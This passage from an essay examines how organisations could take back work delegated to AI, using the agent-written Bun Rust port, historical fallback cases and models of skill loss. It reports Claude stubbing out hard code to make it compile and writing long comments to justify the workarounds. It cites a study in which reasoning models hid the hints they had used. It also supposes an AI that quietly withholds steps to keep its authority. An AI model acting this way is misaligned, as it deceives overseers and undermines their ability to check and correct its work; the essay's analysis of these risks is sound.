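### Whether programmers still understand the code

Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. This is believable, because he had the agents translate as literally as possible, and the samples he prints match almost line for line. Most of what the team already knew therefore remained useful. The close match helps newcomers much less, because they don't know the Zig version.

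That advantage fades as agents keep changing the program. In August, Sumner wrote that "most of Bun's PRs [pull requests, or proposed changes] come from Claude prompting Claude". In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes by the project's bot in a month, against 790 by Sumner. Piirainen is a disappointed user, and the count doesn't show how large or important each change was, but these caveats probably don't account for a twenty-to-one gap.

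The unfinished changes are a backlog of open cases. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found 1,277 open proposals from the bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August, Piirainen put the project's total above 5,000. If humans took over and spent ten minutes deciding what to do with each, they would need about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. They could also close them all and start again, which would be quick but would discard any good fixes.

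The critics were right that the job took more than 11 days. The first stable Rust version came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). In July, Lockwood guessed that the true cost was approaching $800,000, assuming that the work still cost $10,000 a day. But the new code was already in wide use by then. Anthropic's own programming tool had run on it since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

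Claude Fable, the model that wrote the code, also became unavailable soon afterward because of the June export controls, and it was unavailable when Gergely of *The Pulse* met Sumner. Until it returned, an outside company using a program the model had written would have had to rely on its own programmers or another AI to explain the code.

Experiments on how well people understand AI-written code are still small. The programmers who learned less with AI help in Shen and Tamkin's study worked with short pieces of code that they could have read in full. Willison left an agent running for more than 12 hours to build a database extension and concluded that it was "not remotely feasible to review the code". Nobody depended on this personal experiment, but a company could easily end up in the same position with a program it needs.

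Companies can still choose to review the code they merge. Microsoft says its .NET team keeps full ownership of everything it ships. According to daily.dev, reviewing code replaced writing it as the slowest part of the work as a result. A manager who wants faster output will be tempted to cut review, which is also where people learn what the program does.

Some programmers think understanding code matters less now that it is so easy to replace. Willison quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who argued after the port that Bun could be in almost any language within a week or two and that Rust was "expendable". This is largely right for a team with a good AI system and good tests, but the replacement is also written by AI. A team that has stopped trusting AI, or lost access to it, has to go back to reading the code at 300 lines an hour.

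### What stays in the records

People who take back a function may also inherit information that is wrong. *AI Debris* uses its title for whatever an AI system leaves behind after an organization withdraws it and which continues to affect decisions. Victor Frimpong, who wrote the paper, divides this into six kinds:

- lost public trust
- unsettled responsibility
- lost human ability
- distorted data
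- procedures built around the system
- lasting harm to the people it treated unfairly.

Distorted data is the most direct threat to a handover. Suppose a fraud detection system labels a family as high risk in the family's file. After the agency removes the system, a caseworker opens the file, can't tell the label from the facts that someone had checked, and unknowingly repeats the AI's decision.

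Frimpong's best-documented example is the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 to 2019 used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence about taking work back, because officials made decisions alongside the algorithm throughout and the agency's harsh conduct caused much of the damage.

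The paper's other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women's résumés. Amazon has published no review of how its recruiters worked afterward, so any lasting influence on them is a guess, as Frimpong acknowledges. This kind of information is usually missing, because journalists investigate why a company drops an AI system but few people have a reason to study how its staff work a year later.

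Frimpong proposes that an organization withdrawing an AI system should first freeze a record of its decisions, then review what went wrong, repair the harm, let people challenge past decisions and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. He expects organizations to do this only if regulators or buyers require it and the law protects staff who speak up. Freezing the record is the most useful step for a handover and probably the cheapest. It would cost even less if the system had labeled its own entries from the start, so that staff could tell the AI's guesses from facts someone had confirmed.

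### Making a handover possible

The simplest remedy is to store working information outside the AI. The bank in the opening example could require its AI system to record every promise, hold and exception in the same database its loan officers use. Staff could then search for all answers due on Friday without asking the AI.

A rule like this is easy to break without anyone noticing, because an agent with its own memory can work perfectly well from that instead. The bank could check by starting a fresh copy of the agent every week with no memory and access only to the database. If the copy misses a promise, the promise was never in the database. This test costs almost nothing, but it shows only that the information is there. It doesn't show that a loan officer could use it, because a loan officer can't read 3,000 case files in minutes as a model can.

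Logs of past decisions are also too long to read in full. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each entry takes a minute to read, one day's log takes about 167 hours. A log is useful for looking up a single case, but staff taking over need a much shorter list of what is unusual or unfinished.

The reasons recorded in a log may also be incomplete, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. For a handover, it is safer to log things that someone can check, such as the documents the system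 used, the rule it applied and what it told the customer. With that record, a loan officer can honor a promise the system made without knowing why it made it.

Handover documents can be much shorter than the work they describe. Before the Bun port, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Gergely reports was about 600 lines long. Sumner read over the guide and a second file that listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. A new programmer could read the guide in an afternoon and learn why thousands of passages look the way they do. But it explains how to translate the old code rather than how Bun works, and it will become less accurate as the team carries out its plan to make the code more like ordinary Rust. Someone has to be responsible for updating such a document, or it will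 be wrong by the time anyone needs it.

An AI can also write explanations on request, and for a large program this may be the only affordable way to get them. But the reader must still be able to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. During the port, Claude sometimes got code to compile by replacing the difficult parts with empty stand-ins, and it began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to treat a paragraph-long excuse as a sign that the code was wrong. He could see the problem because he had written the first version of Bun, whereas a manager with no programming experience might have found the comments reassuring.

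The bank can't rely on any of these records until someone has tried to work from it. In a rehearsed handover, the bank would pause the AI on 50 open applications without warning the staff, and give those applications to loan officers. The officers would write down where each case stood and what the bank had promised, and a supervisor would compare their answers with the saved messages. Even excellent officers could do badly, because the exercise tests the records rather than their skill, and each wrong answer points to something the system should have recorded. The AI can resume the same afternoon, so the bank loses a few hours of work and learns how long staff would need to establish the status of each case.

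## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Few organizations practice taking a function back, so most of the evidence comes from those that had to try. The table leaves out the Bun and GitHub rewrites because nobody has tried to maintain those programs without AI.

| Case | What people had lost | Gap | What remained | How the loss came to light | Recovery | Taken back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
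| Airline pilots | Some skill at navigating without the computer | Years of rare practice | Licensed pilots, simulators, charts | Simulator tests | Not measured | Until landing, when automation fails |
| Ukraine's grid | Remote control of breakers | None | Crews, manual switches | Cyberattack | Power back in 3–6 hours | For over two months |
| Norsk Hydro | Orders, recipes, production software | None for machine operators | Operators, backups, some printouts | Cyberattack | Weeks; about 800 million kroner | Partly, until computers returned |
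| Asahi | Order and shipping system | Not reported | Brewery staff, phones, fax | Cyberattack | Over six months for the full range | Partly, until computers returned |
| Polish colonoscopy | Possibly some skill at spotting growths | Three months of part-time AI use | The same doctors | Comparison of detection rates | Not measured | Never fully delegated |
| AccComp | Fixed-asset accounting | At least seven years | Vendor's consultants, old program, courses | Questions from clients and the tax agency | About two years; cost unknown | Mostly |
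| US Navy | Navigation by the stars | 5–10 years | Older sailors, manuals, another academy | The Navy saw that GPS had no backup | Courses restored from 2011; cost unknown | As a backup |
| Fogbank | Production method | 11 years before work resumed | Pilot plant, few records, old warheads | Faulty batches | Eight years; $69 million over budget | Yes |
| Astute submarines | Design staff | Several years | Fewer designers, an American builder | Delays and rising costs | First submarine 57 months late, partly for other reasons | Yes, with American help |
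| IRS master file | Full knowledge of the rules in the code | Built up since the 1960s | Running program, a few experts | Failed replacements | Unfinished; billions of dollars | No, moving to new software |
| Probation | Experienced staff | Six years | Public officers, company staff | Missed targets, failing contracts | Still short of staff | Yes |
| Paris water | Local network, customer service | 25 years | City-owned producer, operators' staff | Known in advance | Transfer in 2010; savings claimed | Yes |
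| Pentagon's Claude | Unknown | Under two years | Rival models, older software | Barely tested | Seven months to switch | Mostly no |

The costs cannot be ranked because they cover different things. Hydro's figure is mostly the cost of a sudden disruption, Fogbank's is a cost overrun, and the IRS has been paying for new software rather than for a return to human work.

### Someone still doing the work

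How long a function has been delegated is a poor predictor of how hard it is to take back. Paris took back its water service after 25 years, and the people it hired had been running the same pipes the month before. AccComp could not produce a correct tax report after about seven years, when its one expert had just left.

Outside help also made much of the difference in other cases. AccComp called in its old vendor, the Navy borrowed teaching materials from the Merchant Marine Academy, and the shipyard at Barrow brought in American designers. The Fogbank team had no second plant to get help from and needed eight years. This kind of help would be scarce if every organization in a field had delegated the same work to AI at about the same time.

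Probation is the main exception. The government had thousands of people who knew the job, but there were too few of them for the work, and the service still got worse.

Paris and probation are the only two cases in which a running service was taken back completely and the change lasted. Both services were taken back from companies, whose employees could move with the work. By contrast, Hydro and Asahi went back to their computers as soon as they could. AccComp came closest to a lasting return from a machine, but it later tried to automate some of the steps again.

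### How the loss came to light

In most of these cases, people discovered the loss only when something forced them to try the work. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes that this happens because people who rely on AI may keep performing acceptably while their tasks stay familiar, so the weakness shows only when conditions change.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, is more optimistic. It argues that the loss of an existing skill is easier to spot than other harms to learning, because scores fall on assessments that people used to pass, and that restoring the practice is in principle a simple remedy. This is reasonable for trainee doctors, who are assessed regularly, but AccComp's accountants never had to take such a test. Pilots do have to take such tests, which is why more is known about their weaknesses than about those of almost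 any other profession.

Output figures can also make a recovery look more complete than it is, because they don't show how much people are improvising. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by April 5, 2019, less than three weeks after the attack on Hydro, the company's main extrusion units were running at about 90% and building systems at about 75%. A week later, Hydro still listed its primary metal and rolling plants as normal "with higher degree of manual operation".

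### The cases nobody writes up

These cases are not a random sample, because journalists write about scandals and organizations are happy to describe recoveries they are proud of. Few people write about firms that kept the software because taking a function back would cost too much.

Suppose 100 firms consider taking back a function. Seventy decide it is too expensive, 20 take it back without trouble, and ten struggle, but eight of those succeed. If researchers hear only about the ten that struggled, they will report a success rate of 80%, although only 28 of the 100 firms took the function back.

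The sample also leaves out delegation that did no harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. So the sample probably overrepresents both harmful delegation and the recovery of functions that are hard to take back.

Some of the failures may also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a given date does not prove a loss is permanent. The IRS may still finish replacing its master file, and the probation service may recover.

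### A model of capability and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* describes the loss of skill with an equation. *H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*.

The left side is the speed at which capability changes. People learn at a rate *a*, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). They learn slowly when they know very little and again when close to mastery. The small number *e*, usually 0.01 in the paper, stands for whatever lets people start again from nothing, such as schools. People forget at a rate *b*, and faster the more they delegate.

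If *e* is negligible and *D* stays fixed, capability settles at

*H* = 1 − *bD* / (*a*(1 − *D*)),

and falls to zero once *D* reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, that happens when people delegate about 83% of their tasks.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* gives an alternative equation for where skill settles: (1 − *D*)/(1 − *D* + Δ*D*), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The table compares the two equations, using the same ratio of forgetting to learning for both (Δ = *b*/*a* = 0.2).

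| Share of tasks delegated | Capability in *The enrichment paradox* | Skill in *Path Dependence* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 90% | near 0 | 0.36 |
| 95% | near 0 | 0.21 |

The models differ in how skill declines once it is low. In *The enrichment paradox*, learning and forgetting both shrink in proportion to skill, so skill falls toward zero if forgetting has the larger coefficient. In the rival model, forgetting shrinks faster than learning, so even a little practice preserves some skill. The difference matters to an employer whose staff do 10% of the work by hand, because they would keep about a third of their skill in the rival model and almost none in *The enrichment paradox*. The experiments on skill decay do not show which model is right.

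Both papers also model people as delegating more when the AI does better than they do. In *Path Dependence*, this produces two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and the other with low skill and full delegation. Beginners can end up in the second after delegating only modestly, and experts can too if they delegate heavily enough.

*The enrichment paradox* simulates 100 people and finds that human capability falls most steeply when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. The paper rightly calls this threshold "a model-derived hypothesis". By the paper's own measure, GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, and the losses researchers have measured since are modest or disputed. This doesn't refute the model, since people may take years to change their habits, but it gives little reason to trust the 85% figure.

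The simulations also tested compulsory practice, with AI performing at 90% of expert level. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, they ended up with 0.31 of full capability instead of 0.16. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lost more than two-thirds of full capability. Keeping just over half required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

### Recovery is faster than the paper claims

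*The enrichment paradox* claims that recovery from near zero takes about 1/(*ae*) units of time, and that a society which delegated for a decade "would require centuries" of practice without AI. This does not follow from its equation.

If people stop delegating completely (*D* = 0), the equation has an exact solution. The time to get from zero to capability *H* is

*t* = ln[(*H* + *e*) / (*e*(1 − *H*))] / (*a*(1 + *e*)).

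For *e* = 0.01, reaching *H* = 0.9 takes about 6.7/*a*, while the paper's rule gives 100/*a*. With *a* = 0.05, the paper gives about 2,000 units of time to reach *H* = 0.5, but the exact answer is about 92. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same *e*.

In the equation, learning speeds up as people learn more, so making *e* ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/*a* to the recovery time. The paper's rule, 1/(*ae*), would multiply the recovery time by ten because it assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they did on the first day.

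Recovery can even be faster than the loss. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, full delegation takes about 45 units of time to reduce capability from 0.9 to 0.01, and people who stop delegating get back to 0.9 in about 12. The main problem in the model is that they may not stop, because they have a reason to keep delegating while the AI is available and better than they are. Above 83% delegation, their capability never recovers. This problem is much closer to the five-step argument, in which withdrawal is possible but nobody chooses it.

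### Which cases fit the model

Of the cases, AccComp fits best. Its accountants delegated nearly everything, lost the skill, and largely regained it within about two years of losing the software. That recovery time is consistent with the exact solution, but not with a recovery that takes centuries.

The pilots loosely fit this pattern. They navigate without the computer less often than they steer by hand, and navigation was the weaker skill. But the paper's estimate of how fast pilots forget relies on a single failure rate of 38%, which matches six of the 16 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues. The paper treats this rate as a 38% loss of capability, although that experiment had no earlier scores for comparison.

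The colonoscopy estimate is weaker still. The paper sets *b* at 0.02 a week to reproduce the 21% relative drop among the Polish doctors, with *a* fixed at 1. With those values, the full equation predicts a loss of only about 2% for doctors who do nearly half their cases without AI, as the Polish doctors did. The paper notes that each of these estimates fits one parameter to one number, so a good fit is no evidence for the model.

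Hydro and Asahi do not fit the model, because their workers lacked information rather than skill. Probation fits worst, because performance fell after the government ended the delegation, whereas in the model ending delegation always raises capability.

### Teachers, records and institutions

The equation treats teachers, records and institutions as a single constant, *e*, but in reality they disappear too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses a different kind of model, in which people start as novices, pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts, and then become experts themselves. Automation that removes the novice's job also removes the chance to learn this way.

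Losing the last 1% of a country's practitioners is much more serious than losing the other 99%. Suppose a country needs 1,000 practitioners, and each one can train one newcomer a year, who can then teach others. Rebuilding from ten practitioners would take about seven years, and rebuilding from one would take ten. If there were none left, somebody would have to reinvent the work.

An employer may not notice that this supply is shrinking. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which automate entry-level tasks can keep their senior staff while hiring fewer of the junior people who would have replaced them. The firm looks as capable as before until the senior staff retire. By the paper's own account, the labor data are consistent with this argument but do not isolate junior software jobs.

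Another omission is shared knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model an economy in which individual effort adds to a common stock of knowledge. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis helps one patient and adds slightly to what medicine knows. If accurate AI advice leads people to stop making this effort, the common stock can vanish. Better ways of pooling human knowledge make such a collapse less likely. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

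Based on this model, a summary from MIT suggests the drastic remedy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on AI accuracy. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations and that including them would change its results about stability. This omission is serious because most of the cases in the table recovered through older people passing on what they knew.

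### When a fallback is worth its price

Keeping a fallback is worthwhile if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of needing it times the loss it would avoid:

*c* < *pL*.

A fallback that costs $2 million a year and has a 2% chance of being needed in any year has to avert a loss of at least $100 million to justify its cost.

This assumes the fallback works. Only about 20% of the artillery units that Blackman assessed could switch to manual methods and keep firing. If the $2 million fallback were that unreliable, the loss would have to be $500 million to justify the cost. Spending a little more on drills could easily be better value than keeping a cheap fallback that usually fails.

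A partial fallback can save much more than it costs. DNV's *The Norsk Hydro cyberattack* puts the cost of that incident at $70 million. If Hydro had faced a 2% yearly chance of such an attack, and up-to-date printed orders would have halved the cost, the printouts would have been worth $700,000 a year. The 2% is invented, but printing a list of orders every week surely costs much less than $700,000 a year.

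By the same rule, people should let many skills lapse, although Penttinen's *Technology-induced erosion of skills* warns against losing expertise in work for which they remain accountable.

When nobody knows the probability of a loss, it helps to calculate the break-even probability. A fallback that costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss pays for itself if the chance of that loss is above 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. It is often easier to judge whether a risk is above that level than to estimate it exactly. But for the largest losses, such as the end of human self-government, almost any probability justifies almost any expense, so the calculation doesn't help a government decide where to spend first.

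The rule also leaves out bargaining power. A customer that can do without a supplier will probably get better terms, even if it never leaves. A fallback for AI may be worth having for the same reason.

### Functions that no human ever performed

The cases all concern work that people once did, or at least understood. A superintelligent AI might run functions that no human ever performed, such as coordinating millions of household batteries second by second to keep a power grid stable. People could not take such a function back because they never had it, and they would have no retired workers or old manuals to learn it from.

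The volume of decisions is a separate obstacle to taking a function back. If an AI system makes ten million decisions a day and a person needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take more than 100,000 people working eight hours a day. A large country could employ that many people but could not train them in a week.

The models' predictions here are pessimistic. In *The enrichment paradox*, once AI matches human experts, any delegation keeps growing until people delegate everything, unless a rule limits it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human capacity would cost so much that institutions would rationally decline to do it. The paper does not estimate the threshold, leaving that as a research question.

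People would not always have to reproduce what the AI did, though. They need electricity more than a particular way of balancing the grid. Humans might be able to run a simpler grid with more spare power stations, but it would cost more. Organizations in the table made similar compromises. Asahi sold fewer products for a time, and the probation service now supervises some people less.

A plan for withdrawing authority from AI could therefore specify a smaller service that people can run, and preserve the equipment for it. Ukraine's crews could work by hand only because the distributors had kept the old switches. But a smaller service may not be enough if a population has come to depend on the larger one. If AI-run farms fed twice as many people as human-run farms could, returning to human-run farms would cause famine.

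### AI as a help in recovery

No organization in the table is known to have had a capable AI teacher for relearning the work. AccComp's accountants came closest, since they could open the old program and copy its reports. A modern AI system could set learners exercises, explain each mistake and answer questions at any hour. In the equation, good teaching raises *a*, and doubling *a* halves the recovery time. Past recovery times may therefore be a poor guide to future ones.

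Whether people learn while using AI depends on how they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people used AI more when requests were cheaper, but how well they later did without it was more closely tied to how much they kept reasoning on their own than to how often they asked for help. That study used a simulated assistant and a short task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise finds that people hand over less of the work when feedback encourages them to think about how they use an assistant.

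AI could also write the documentation that busy staff never get around to, and keep it up to date. It could simplify the work as well. Reading the 535,000 lines of the old Bun code would take one person about 45 weeks. If an AI system wrote a version with only the most important tenth of the functions and a tenth of the code, a person could read it in under five weeks. Programmers seldom have time to write a simpler spare version of a working program, but AI makes this much less work.

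How useful AI teaching and documentation are depends on why people want the function back. If a supplier has gone bankrupt or a government has blocked one model, another AI can teach and document just as well. If people have stopped trusting AI in general, they have reason to doubt its lessons too. A system acting to keep its authority could leave out an important step, and a beginner would probably not notice. It would be safer to have the AI teach and document while people still trust it and human experts can still check the results.

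People would also need to check, without relying on AI, what the staff had learned. *Policy myopia* describes a future in which people can formally contest AI decisions, but the auditors are AI systems too and objections almost never succeed. Fallback training could become a similar formality if an AI both taught and certified the staff. A government could test the idea in one benefits office by having an AI system prepare the staff to run a reduced service, then switching the system off for a week. Human inspectors could count how many claims the staff handled and how many they got wrong.
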